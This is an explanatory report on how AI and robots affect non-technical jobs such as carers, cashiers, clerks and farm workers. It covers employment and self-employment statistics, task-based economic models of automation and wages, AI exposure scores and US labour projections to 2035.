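# AI and non-technical work: who loses jobs, who gains, and what helps people who will not start a business

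## Workers, founders and the ways a person can gain from AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering a customer's question, sorting invoices or planning a delivery route. Robots combine such software with arms, wheels and sensors to do physical work. Both can affect people in non-technical work, which is paid work other than building or running technology, such as cleaning, caring, selling, driving, answering calls, clerical work and farm labour. These workers may lose jobs or hours to machines, do the same job with better tools, or notice little change. Whatever happens to their jobs, they may also benefit as customers, savers or citizens. Starting a company with AI's help suits some of them, but most people in rich countries work for an employer, and few employ others.

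### How many people do this work

Care is the largest single line of work in the United States. Home health and personal care aides held 4.3 million jobs in May 2025, ahead of retail salespersons and fast food and counter workers with 3.9 million each, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). The Bureau is the US government's agency for labour data. Of the ten largest occupations, only registered nurses and general managers earned more than the national average of $69,770 a year. The other eight, all of them non-technical, had 26 million jobs between them, or one in six of the country's 155.5 million wage and salary jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) has the detail by occupation:

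| US occupation, May 2025 | Jobs (millions) | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.31 | $36,120 |
| Retail salespersons | 3.90 | $37,310 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.85 | $32,150 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, all kinds | 3.28 | $53,310 |
| Cashiers | 3.09 | $33,180 |
| Customer service representatives | 2.60 | $46,590 |
| General office clerks | 2.46 | $46,420 |
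| Janitors and cleaners | 2.21 | $38,760 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 2.06 | $59,710 |
| Nursing assistants | 1.45 | $42,700 |
| Light truck drivers | 0.98 | $48,770 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.86 | $37,080 |

The pay column overstates what part-time workers earn. The Bureau multiplies average hourly pay by 2,080 hours, a full-time year, so a cashier who works 20 hours a week earns about half the amount shown. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, private households and most farms. It therefore omits nannies whom families pay directly, and its count of 41,050 taxi drivers excludes self-employed drivers.

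Farm workers therefore need a separate count, and estimates vary by source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Agricultural Workers* lists 831,900 jobs in 2025, including 546,800 in crops, nurseries and greenhouses, with median pay of $35,890 a year. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) compared several counts for 2023. A census of employers' records found 1.37 million jobs in the whole agricultural sector that July, and 878,000 in crop and animal production alone. A survey of workers hired directly by farms found 781,000 in July but an average of 680,000 over the year. The counts differ partly because farm work is seasonal and partly because labour contractors supply some of the crews.

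Services employed 51 percent of the world's workers in 2019, up from 34 percent in 1991, while agriculture's share fell from 44 to 27 percent, according to estimates from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) charted in Voronoi's *The Service Sector now Represents about Half of Global Employment* (2024). In 2021, agriculture employed 48 percent of workers in Africa, 29.3 percent in Asia and 5.1 percent in Europe, according to *Employment indicators 2000–2021* (2023) from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). A machine that replaces field labour would therefore affect a much larger share of workers in Africa than in Europe.

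### Employees, employers and people who work alone

In ILO statistics an employee is someone whose contract provides pay that does not depend on the revenue of the organisation, as Our World in Data's *Share of workers who are employees vs. GDP per capita* (2026) explains. The self-employed are everyone else. They include employers, who run an employer firm (a business with at least one paid employee), and own-account workers, who have no paid staff; their situation is also known as solo self-employment. Contributing family workers, who help in a relative's shop or on the family farm, also belong to the self-employed. JILPT's *Composition by status in employment* (2026), from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, collects the ILO's figures for 24 countries, among them these:

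| Share of all workers, 2024 (%) | Employees | Employers | Own-account | Family workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 94.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| United States | 93.8 | counted with own-account | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Germany | 91.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 86.8 | 1.6 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | 76.8 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| Brazil | 69.5 | 4.2 | 25.1 | 1.3 |
| Indonesia (2023) | 46.0 | 3.4 | 37.0 | 13.7 |
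| India | 24.2 | 3.3 | 55.0 | 15.9 |

The share of workers who are employers hardly depends on how rich a country is. It is 4.0 percent in Germany and 3.3 percent in India, and the highest share among the 21 countries with a separate figure for employers is Australia's 6.9 percent. The share in own-account and family work differs much more, at 4.5 percent in Germany and 70.9 percent in India.

The American figure of 6.1 percent understates business ownership because US statisticians count the owner of an incorporated business as a wage and salary worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that such owners are legally employees of their corporations. FRED's *Employment Level* (2026), a series from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts incorporated owners at 6.9 million in December 2025. The matching FRED series for unincorporated self-employed workers stood at 9.7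 million, for a total of 16.6 million. PPIC's *Self-Employment in California*, a fact sheet from the Public Policy Institute of California, gives a national self-employment rate of 9.9 percent for 2024 and reports that 24 percent of self-employed people outside California have at least one paid employee. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that 2.4 percent of American workers, or about one in forty, employ somebody else.

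The rate of unincorporated self-employment outside farming in the United States also fell, from 7.0 percent at the end of 2003 to 5.7 percent at the end of 2023. Part of that fall may be due to self-employed people incorporating their businesses, since the number of incorporated owners in California rose by 21.2 percent between 2019 and 2024.

In poor countries, self-employment is common because there are too few wage jobs. The typical own-account worker there farms a small plot or sells goods on the street, and much of the work is for subsistence, which feeds the household and leaves little over. Most such work is also informal. The United Nations' *Decent work and employment* reports that 57.8 percent of the world's workers were in informal employment in 2024, without adequate social security or legal protection. According to ILO findings summarised by eTrade for all, nearly 300 million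 workers earn less than $3 a day. Both totals include some employees, so they do not measure subsistence self-employment exactly, but they show that a high rate of self-employment does not mean a country has many founders.

### Terms for what AI does to a job

Displacement is the loss of a job or paid hours because a machine or program now does the work. When a supermarket installs self-checkout tills and cuts a cashier's week from 30 hours to 20, the tills have displaced ten hours of her work, even though she still has a job.

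Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A customer service representative, who spends the day reading and writing messages, is highly exposed. In August 2026 the US government began publishing exposure categories for all 831 occupations in its employment projections, and TechInformed, a trade publication, lists customer service representatives among the 206 in the top category. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that high exposure is not a forecast that jobs will disappear or wages will fall, and that low exposure does not make an occupation safe. Most of the underlying measures concern language software, so they barely account for robots that clean floors or pick fruit.

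Automation means AI does a task in place of a person, while complementary use means AI helps a person do it. A parcel company automates a task when its chatbot tells callers where their packages are. The use is complementary when the chatbot drafts a reply that an agent corrects and sends. Complementary use can also displace workers. Suppose drafting help lets each of 100 agents handle a third more calls. If the number of calls stays the same, the company needs only 75 agents. If cheaper service brings in enough extra calls, all 100 keep their jobs.

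Necessity entrepreneurship is starting a business because no acceptable job is available. An example is a clerk who loses her job, cannot find another office job and starts cleaning houses. A clerk who leaves a secure job to open a bookkeeping firm, with clients already waiting, is pursuing an opportunity instead. The two may look alike in a business register, so a rise in new businesses can reflect either more opportunities or a shortage of jobs.

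### Five ways of gaining

A person can benefit from AI through wages, lower prices, income from their own business, ownership of capital, and public payments or services. For example, a cleaner in an American hotel might work full time at $17.83 an hour, the average for her occupation in May 2025. The other amounts in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

When a hotel buys a robot to vacuum its corridors, a cleaner there can finish more rooms in a shift. Her wage rises if the hotel shares the saving or has to compete with other hotels for staff, and an extra dollar an hour is worth $2,080 over a year of full-time work. If the hotel decides it needs fewer cleaners, she may lose her job.

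A worker can gain from lower prices without any change at work. If she spends $35,000 a year and AI makes what she buys 2 percent cheaper, she saves $700 a year. The gain depends on what she buys, so cheaper legal advice doesn't help her if she never pays a lawyer.

She could also leave the hotel and work for herself cleaning flats, using a program to answer enquiries and write invoices. She would keep whatever customers pay beyond her costs, but she would lose income when she was sick or had no bookings.

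Owning capital means holding assets that earn income, such as shares. If a worker has $5,000 in a retirement account and AI raises its value by 10 percent, she gains $500. An investor with $5 million gains $500,000 from the same rise. This difference matters more as a larger share of national income goes to profits instead of pay.

Finally, the government may tax some of the profits and send her a payment, or use the money for her child's nursery place. She can benefit without a job or savings, but only if the legislature passes the law and keeps it in force.

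The five gains differ in size for someone like her. If she loses her job to the robot, she still gains $1,200 in this example from cheaper goods and her retirement account, but she loses about $37,000 in pay. Only a large public payment or a new source of earnings could close that gap.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have several ways to find out whether such things happen, and some are better than others at separating the effect of AI from other changes happening at the same time.

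In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives something. Suppose 1,000 displaced clerks apply for a training course with 500 places and the organisers draw lots. The winners and losers will be alike, on average, in age, skill and determination, so a large gap in their later earnings is good evidence that the course caused it. With small groups, a gap can still arise by luck. A trial also measures the effect of one course in one place. Its results can't be used to predict what would happen if a government trained a million people for the same few openings, because graduates might take jobs that others would have had. Researchers also can't randomly assign AI to some national economies and not others.

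A before-and-after comparison with a comparison group lets researchers estimate the effects of events they do not control. Suppose one hotel chain brings in cleaning robots and a similar chain does not. The average cleaner's week falls from 36 hours to 32 in the first chain and from 36 to 35 in the second, perhaps because tourism is weak. The estimated effect of the robots is the difference between the two changes, a loss of three hours. The method assumes that, without robots, hours in both chains would have changed by the same amount. If the first chain bought robots because it was already in trouble, the estimate is wrong.

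Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) followed 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8 percent. That is about 20,000 fewer jobs, or 100,000 fewer than if these occupations had kept pace. The figures are a useful warning, but they don't show how much of the gap is due to AI and how much to moving call centres abroad or to weak demand. They may also lag behind events, because the underlying survey pools three years of responses to estimate which jobs each workplace contains.

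An economic model is a set of equations that describes how firms and workers respond to one another. An economist might assume that robots can do a fifth of a cleaner's tasks at half the cost, then calculate the effect on wages, prices and employment. Working through a model can reveal an effect that intuition misses or show which assumption a conclusion depends on, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true. Two careful economists may reach opposite results because they disagree about how cheap robots will become.

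The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total US employment, including farm jobs and the self-employed, will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. The agency advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the changes, not the exact values. It usually adjusts for new technologies only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change, so its projections could miss a sudden shift. Few people go back to check old predictions, but *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares earlier automation forecasts with what happened to American occupations between 2019 and 2024.

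## What economic models say about automation and wages

### Production as a range of tasks

Economists usually model automation as a change in who or what does each task, then work out the effects on jobs and pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, which in a supermarket include ordering stock, unloading lorries, filling shelves, taking payment and cleaning floors. For each task, the firm uses whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine (including software).

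Moving a task from people to machines pushes wages in two directions. The displacement effect lowers them, because the people who did the task now compete for the tasks that remain. The productivity effect raises them, because cheaper production leaves customers with more to spend, and firms need more people for the work machines still can't do. Technology can also create new tasks, such as freeing a jammed warehouse robot. In the model, new tasks always raise both the demand for workers and the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

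In the simplest version, every task takes an equal slice of spending. If people do 60 percent of the tasks, they receive 60 percent of the income, so the average wage follows from one line:

wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

If output per worker is $100,000 a year and labour's share of output is 0.60, the wage is $60,000. Suppose machines then take over a tenth of the tasks people do, and the share falls to 0.54. With no change in output, the wage drops to $54,000. Output per worker has to rise just over 11 percent, to $111,111, to bring the wage back to $60,000. A 5 percent rise leaves the wage at $56,700, while a 20 percent rise lifts it to $64,800. If new tasks for people restore the share to 0.60, the 5 percent rise gives a wage of $63,000.

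Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to explain why US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They attributed the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. They inferred these effects from industry-level data, without observing tasks directly, so their estimates of how much each factor contributed are only as reliable as the model.

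### So-so automation

How much output rises depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the person. With the number of workers and machines held fixed, output per worker rises by roughly the share of tasks moved from people to machines times the natural logarithm of the ratio of human cost to machine cost. If machines do the 6 percent of tasks in the example for 20 percent less than people did, output per worker rises by only about 1.3 percent, and the wage falls by nearly 9 percent. For the wage to hold steady, the machines would have to do those tasks at about a sixth of the human cost.

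Economists use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are only slightly better than the workers they replace. Workers lose the whole task, but the savings are too small to create much work elsewhere. Self-checkout is a plausible example, since customers do the scanning without pay and groceries cost about the same as before. In the model, a mediocre machine can therefore hurt wages more than an excellent one. If the machine later improves, output rises without further displacement, because people have already lost the task.

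### When cheaper output adds jobs

The task model describes a whole economy. Within one industry, the number of jobs depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts from the identity that employment equals the quantity people buy divided by output per worker.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Bessen argues that elasticity changes because people have many possible uses for a product and buy for the most valuable ones first. When cloth was expensive, a fall in price let people buy a second shirt, then curtains. Once they had all the shirts and curtains they wanted, a further fall in price increased sales very little.

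American cotton mills fit this account. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Bessen's estimates of the elasticity of demand, which he calls very rough, later fall close to zero. For cotton they fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. The US industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the later losses.

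A small formula gives a feel for the sizes. Let s be the share of the work that machines take over and e the elasticity. Assume the machines cost nothing, labour is the only other cost, and competition forces the price down to cost. Each unit now needs 1 − s as much labour, and its price falls by the same factor. Sales grow by (1 − s)^(−e). Multiplying sales by labour per unit gives the change in employment:

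jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

If automation cuts the labor needed per unit of output by 30% and prices fall by the same percentage, 100 jobs become about 84 when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stay at 100 when it is 1, and become about 120 when it is 1.5.

Most of the formula's omissions make its job estimates too optimistic. Firms also pay for rent, materials and the machines themselves. If wages are only half the price, automating 30 percent of the work cuts the price by 15 percent instead of 30, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the 100 jobs become 89 instead of 120. The result is the same if wages are the whole cost but the firm keeps half the saving as profit. The formula also leaves out two factors that can add jobs. Better quality can attract more customers at any given price, and customers can create jobs in other industries by spending their savings there.

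The model also breaks down near full automation. If the elasticity is above 1, it predicts that employment grows without limit as s approaches 1, but there are no jobs when machines do everything. As Bessen points out, demand for a product stops mattering to workers once nobody needs them to make it. Even if total employment stays steady, the same 100 people may not keep working. In a companion article, *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) expects that workers may have to make disruptive moves to new industries even without mass unemployment.

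### Which tasks the machine takes

Two jobs can lose the same number of tasks to automation and end up with opposite changes in pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this by ranking tasks by how much specialised knowledge they need. In their model, a worker can do any task at or below her own level but none above it, and she must be able to do every task in the job that a machine doesn't. So only people who can do the hardest remaining task can compete for the job.

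If software takes over a job's simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, almost anyone can do what remains, so more people enter and pay falls. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, an account of a talk by Autor, uses Uber as an example of technology opening a job to more people and lowering its pay.

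Two kinds of American clerk show the pattern between 1980 and 2018:

| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | Hourly pay after inflation, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks no longer did filing and basic arithmetic, but they still handled the difficult discrepancies. Inventory clerks were left with counting stock and filling shelves after computers took over the tracking and pricing calculations.

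Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 US occupations, counting a task as expert if its description used rare words tied to one field. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that wages rose by 18 percent where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Employment in those occupations fell. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose workers.

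Another possible explanation for the accounting clerks is that businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, so they needed fewer clerks once each clerk worked faster. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model excludes it by assuming an elasticity above 1. According to Bessen's history, an industry's elasticity can fall below 1.

### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

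Adding up the tasks that AI can do makes sense only if the tasks are independent, but often one badly done task spoils the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs by multiplying the quality of all the tasks together. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Automating one task can raise a worker's output and pay, even if the software does that task worse, because the worker has more time for the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. For example, a cook spends two hours each on planning, shopping, cooking and serving, and the day's output is the product of the quality of the four tasks. If each quality is 1, output is 1. Software then takes over the shopping but does it half as well. The cook now has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other tasks, and if quality rises in proportion to time,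 each reaches 1.33. Output rises by 19 percent, to 0.5 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 1.19.

If the same half-quality software also does the planning, output falls back to 1, and automating a third task lowers it to 0.5. If the software improves until it matches the cook's original quality at all four tasks, the restaurant can get the old output with no cook. Pay can therefore rise through a long period of partial automation and then end abruptly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of tasks matters, because much of the gain comes only when AI is good enough to do several neighbouring steps in a row.

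A firm's incentive to automate a task also depends on how many of the job's other tasks still need a worker. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines a $10 million investment to automate one task. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still needs the worker. If no others remain, the firm saves the whole wage. On that reasoning, lorry drivers and warehouse pickers, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, are at greater risk than management consultants, although consultants score much higher on exposure.

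None of this assumes that a job's tasks stay the same, and firms do change them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a firm may keep a senior job while dropping the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million US job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, the advertised work became less exposed to AI. About half of that shift came from firms advertising different jobs, and about 40 percent from firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. Advertisements show what employers ask for, which may differ from what people do once hired.

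### A call-centre agent, a home carer and a fruit picker

**The call-centre agent** faces weak demand growth. Few people will ring their bank more often just because calls are cheaper to answer, so an elasticity of 0.2 is a reasonable guess. If AI takes 30 percent of the work, the formula turns 100 jobs into about 75. The effect on pay depends on how the company uses the software. If a chatbot handles lost passwords and parcel queries, people are left with the angry and complicated callers, and the expertise model predicts fewer agents on better pay. If a program gives beginners the right answer, more people can do the job, and the model predicts more agents on lower pay. Linked tasks give the agent limited protection, because understanding a problem and solving it depend on each other within a call, but a badly handled call doesn't spoil the next one. Autor and Thompson note that teams of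 humans and computers beat either alone at chess only briefly, and they suspect customer service may be following the same course.

A home carer does many tasks in one visit, including washing, lifting, cooking, noticing a new bruise and providing company. Software can write up the visit and plan the route. Even if a machine did the laundry too, someone would still have to help the client out of bed, so partial automation should make the carer's remaining time more valuable. Her pay may not rise, though, particularly if a public programme sets the hourly rate. Such a programme often has a fixed budget, which makes the price elasticity of demand exactly 1. If each visit costs less, the same money buys more visits, and the number of carers stays the same.

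A carer's wage is more at risk from the automation of other people's jobs than of her own. In Autor and Thompson's model, a displaced bookkeeper can become a carer, but a carer can't become a bookkeeper without training. They cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that workers displaced from routine jobs mainly push down the pay of less-educated workers. The productivity effect helps her, since richer households buy more care.

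A fruit picker has few tasks, which is the situation Imas worries about. Finding ripe fruit and removing it without bruising is most of the job, and it is also the expert part. A robot that does it leaves crates to carry and perhaps a machine to supervise. Cheaper picking won't sell enough extra fruit to make up for the lost work, because the picker's wage is a small part of the shop price. If wages are 20 percent of the price and robots do 70 percent of the picking at no cost, the price falls by 14 percent. Keeping every picker employed would then take a price elasticity of demand of about 8, higher than Bessen's estimate for cars in 1910. A single region could do better by taking sales from its rivals, at the expense of pickers there. If the robot costs nearly as much as the crew, it is so-so automation and the price barely falls, although a farm that can't find a crew may buy it anyway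 and displace nobody.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

Economists who agree on the equations still reach opposite forecasts, largely because they disagree about whether automation will stay partial. Bessen looked at 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, the lift operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. That supports the optimists, but he wrote in 2019, when AI failed at most of what an office worker does, and he limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years for this reason. Linked tasks also protect workers only while at least one of those tasks needs a person.

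Optimists also expect people to want far more of what AI makes cheap. This is plausible for health care, legal help and tutoring, which many people now go without, but much less so for invoices and phone queries. Rising demand for tutoring does little for a clerk who cannot become a tutor.

Optimists and pessimists disagree most about new tasks. Autor and Thompson estimate that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that such work pays a premium because the knowledge it needs is scarce, and that wartime plant construction seems to have helped local workers into it, so governments can encourage it. A pessimist can accept all of this and still worry about how soon the benefits arrive and who gets them. Autor and Thompson say that new expertise usually helps different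 people from those who lost the old kind, and that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising after the Industrial Revolution began. Palagashvili's Senate testimony, *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), cites a national survey in which 11 percent of US firms using AI had created new tasks with it and 10 percent had replaced tasks. These early figures don't settle the matter because they count firms rather than workers. A firm that replaces a thousand people's tasks counts the same as one that creates a task for a single employee.

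Another, more technical assumption is how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. If tasks are poor substitutes, machines keep spreading into more of them and workers crowd into the rest, which eventually cancels the productivity gain exactly, so wages stagnate. If tasks are good substitutes, automation can leave some work to people and wages can keep growing. Gans and Goldfarb reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that workers benefit when tasks need one another, because they study the tasks within a single job, while *Data-Driven Automation* covers the whole economy over the long run.

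All these models also assume that human work remains scarce enough to earn a wage, but some economists ask what happens if capital eventually replaces all labour. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

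## Forecasts and scores of which jobs are at risk

To apply the task model to real occupations, economists usually use exposure scores, which estimate how much of each job a machine could do.

### How researchers build an exposure score

Most American scores start from O*NET, a government database that splits around 800 occupations into tasks. Researchers have people or a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) rate how well AI could do each task or how much it could speed it up. They then average the ratings to get one number for each occupation.

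Several later scores borrow from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock (2023). Human experts and GPT-4 rated tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time needed. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) looked at abilities instead of tasks. They asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications relate to the abilities that jobs require, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' comparison of five measures. This question is looser than asking how much time AI would save, and the data date from 2020, before ChatGPT.

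Neither score measures whether people use AI for the work. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a score called observed exposure, which adds records of real use. A task counts only if it is feasible according to the Eloundou ratings and people use Claude for it enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does the task outright and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

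The two approaches can give very different results. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. In computing and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work, while observed use of Claude covers 33 percent. Some of that gap may exist because Anthropic's records don't include the use of rival chatbots.

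Gmyrek, Berg, Kamiński and colleagues (2025) based the ILO's index, presented in *Generative AI and jobs*, on 29,753 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. They took a sample of 2,861 tasks, collected 52,558 judgements from 1,640 workers on how far AI could automate them, and compared the results with several rounds of discussion among international experts. About 25 percent of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the most exposed category (Párraga Pérez, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, 2025). The share with some exposure is 11 percent in low-income countries and 34 percent in rich ones because the mix of jobs differs, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*.

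### A clerk, a cook and a farmhand

Suppose a data entry clerk spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week typing paper forms into a database, 8 emailing people about missing details and 8 filing. If typing and email each rate 1 on the Eloundou scale and filing rates 0, her theoretical score, weighted by hours, is (24 + 8) ÷ 40, or 0.80. If companies have Claude do the typing outright but only help with emails, and help counts half, her observed score is (24 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or 0.70.

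A cook spends 36 hours preparing food and cleaning, and 4 on menus and supply orders. A language model could speed up the menus and orders, so his theoretical score is 0.10. A farmhand spends 38 hours picking, pruning and driving a tractor, and 2 keeping spraying records. If the record-keeping needs a special app, that task gets a rating of 0.5, and his theoretical score is 0.025. Both have an observed score of 0 if too few people use Claude for such paperwork to reach Anthropic's threshold.

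These hours and ratings are made up, but Anthropic's published scores follow the same pattern. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers have 67 percent coverage. The 30 percent of American workers with a score of zero include cooks, dishwashers and bartenders. AI still cannot do physical farm work such as pruning trees.

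### Scores that count robots

Scores based on what language models can do are low for manual work, regardless of what robots can do. In a study that first appeared in 2013, Frey and Osborne assessed how susceptible more than 700 US occupations were to computers and computer-controlled machines. They concluded that 47 percent of jobs faced a high risk, with routine, low-paid work the most vulnerable. They expected machines to struggle with creative work, social skills and handling objects in awkward settings.

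Researchers at the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compared those risks with a newer score from Microsoft. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) built that score from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, taking into account how often the AI succeeded. The two scores use different scales, so the comparison below is useful mainly for seeing how the jobs rank on each.

| US occupation | Frey and Osborne risk (%) | Microsoft AI score (%) | Employment change, 2019–24 (%) |
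|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99 | 40 | −50.7 |
| Switchboard operators | 96 | 35 | −47.5 |
| Painters' and plasterers' helpers | 94 | 3 | −33.5 |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 93 | 1 | +28.0 |
| Roofers' helpers | 72 | 1 | −42.3 |
| Personal financial advisers | 58 | 35 | +28.7 |
| Management analysts | 13 | 35 | +25.9 |

The Chicago Fed compared Microsoft's scores with Frey and Osborne's risk ratings for 73 occupations, most of them near the top or bottom of Microsoft's ranking. Jobs that Frey and Osborne rated riskier had lower Microsoft scores, averaging 17.1 percent for high risk, 20.7 percent for moderate risk and 28.1 percent for low risk. Telephone work is exposed on both measures. Forklift drivers, whom US statistics count among truck and tractor operators, face a threat from warehouse robots but hardly any from chatbots.

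### What a score leaves out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics built its exposure categories from five measures, ranking occupations on each and grouping those with similar ranks. A "very high" rating therefore means a job is more exposed than most others, though AI may still be unable to do most of it. The theoretical measures are long out of date because they assume AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier. All five also treat a job's tasks or abilities as independent, an assumption Gans and Goldfarb reject in their model of linked tasks.

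Exposure scores also don't measure demand. Theoretical exposure is 90 percent for office and administrative jobs and 94 percent for computing and mathematical jobs. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office jobs will shrink by 4.0 percent between 2025 and 2035, while computing and mathematical jobs will grow by 7.3 percent. It expects companies to want many more digital tools, but fewer clerks as automation spreads.

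Anthropic found only a slight link between its coverage score and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for each extra 10 points of coverage. At that rate, growth for data entry clerks, at 67 percent coverage, would be about 4 points lower than for cooks, at zero. The Eloundou ratings alone showed no such link. The link is weak confirmation of Anthropic's score because, according to the Bureau's slides, it had used the Felten and Eloundou scores to pick occupations for closer study.

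### Who holds the exposed jobs, and who could move

Anthropic compared the quarter of American workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had no exposure, using survey data from just before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average, tended to be older and were 16 percentage points more likely to be female. Among them, 17.4 percent had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of unexposed workers. But the exposed group includes both financial analysts and data entry clerks, who would have very different prospects after losing a job.

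*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores occupations on adaptive capacity, meaning how well their workers could manage a change of job. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the index combines savings, age, the density of the local labour market and how well skills transfer to other work. It covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of the US workforce.

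Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71 percent) are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. About half would be if exposure and capacity were unrelated. Another 6.1 million are in occupations with high exposure and low capacity, many of them clerical and administrative. About 86 percent of these 6.1 million workers are women, and the group is more common in small cities and college towns, especially in the Mountain West and parts of the Midwest, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university.

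Suppose the same software displaces a financial analyst in Chicago and a 58-year-old university secretary in a college town. The analyst has a year's pay saved and hundreds of possible employers nearby, while the secretary has only a month's pay saved and has lost her job at the town's only large employer. The index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it can't identify these two people, but it does show which occupations have more people in the secretary's position.

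### What forecasters expect now

In its latest ten-year projections, published in August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the largest job losses in office and administrative support, at 752,100. The bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists cashiers first, with a projected loss of 200,600 jobs, followed by general office clerks with 156,200 and customer service representatives with 141,800. TechInformed gives the figures for typists and data entry.

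| US group or occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 (%) |
|---|---|
| Healthcare support | +13.3 |
| All occupations | +3.5 |
| Sales | −1.4 |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0 |
| Customer service representatives | −5.3 |
| General office clerks | −6.0 |
| Cashiers | −6.5 |
| Data entry keyers | −26 |
| Word processors and typists | −34 |

AI is only one cause of these declines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects online shopping to reduce sales jobs, and mobile data capture and software that reads printed text to replace data entry. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the main assumptions are that technology and productivity will advance at roughly their historical pace and that the projections need not anticipate recessions. The projected loss of customer service jobs already looks low. Employment in these jobs fell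 by 130,180 in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reports, nearly as much as the Bureau projects for the whole following decade.

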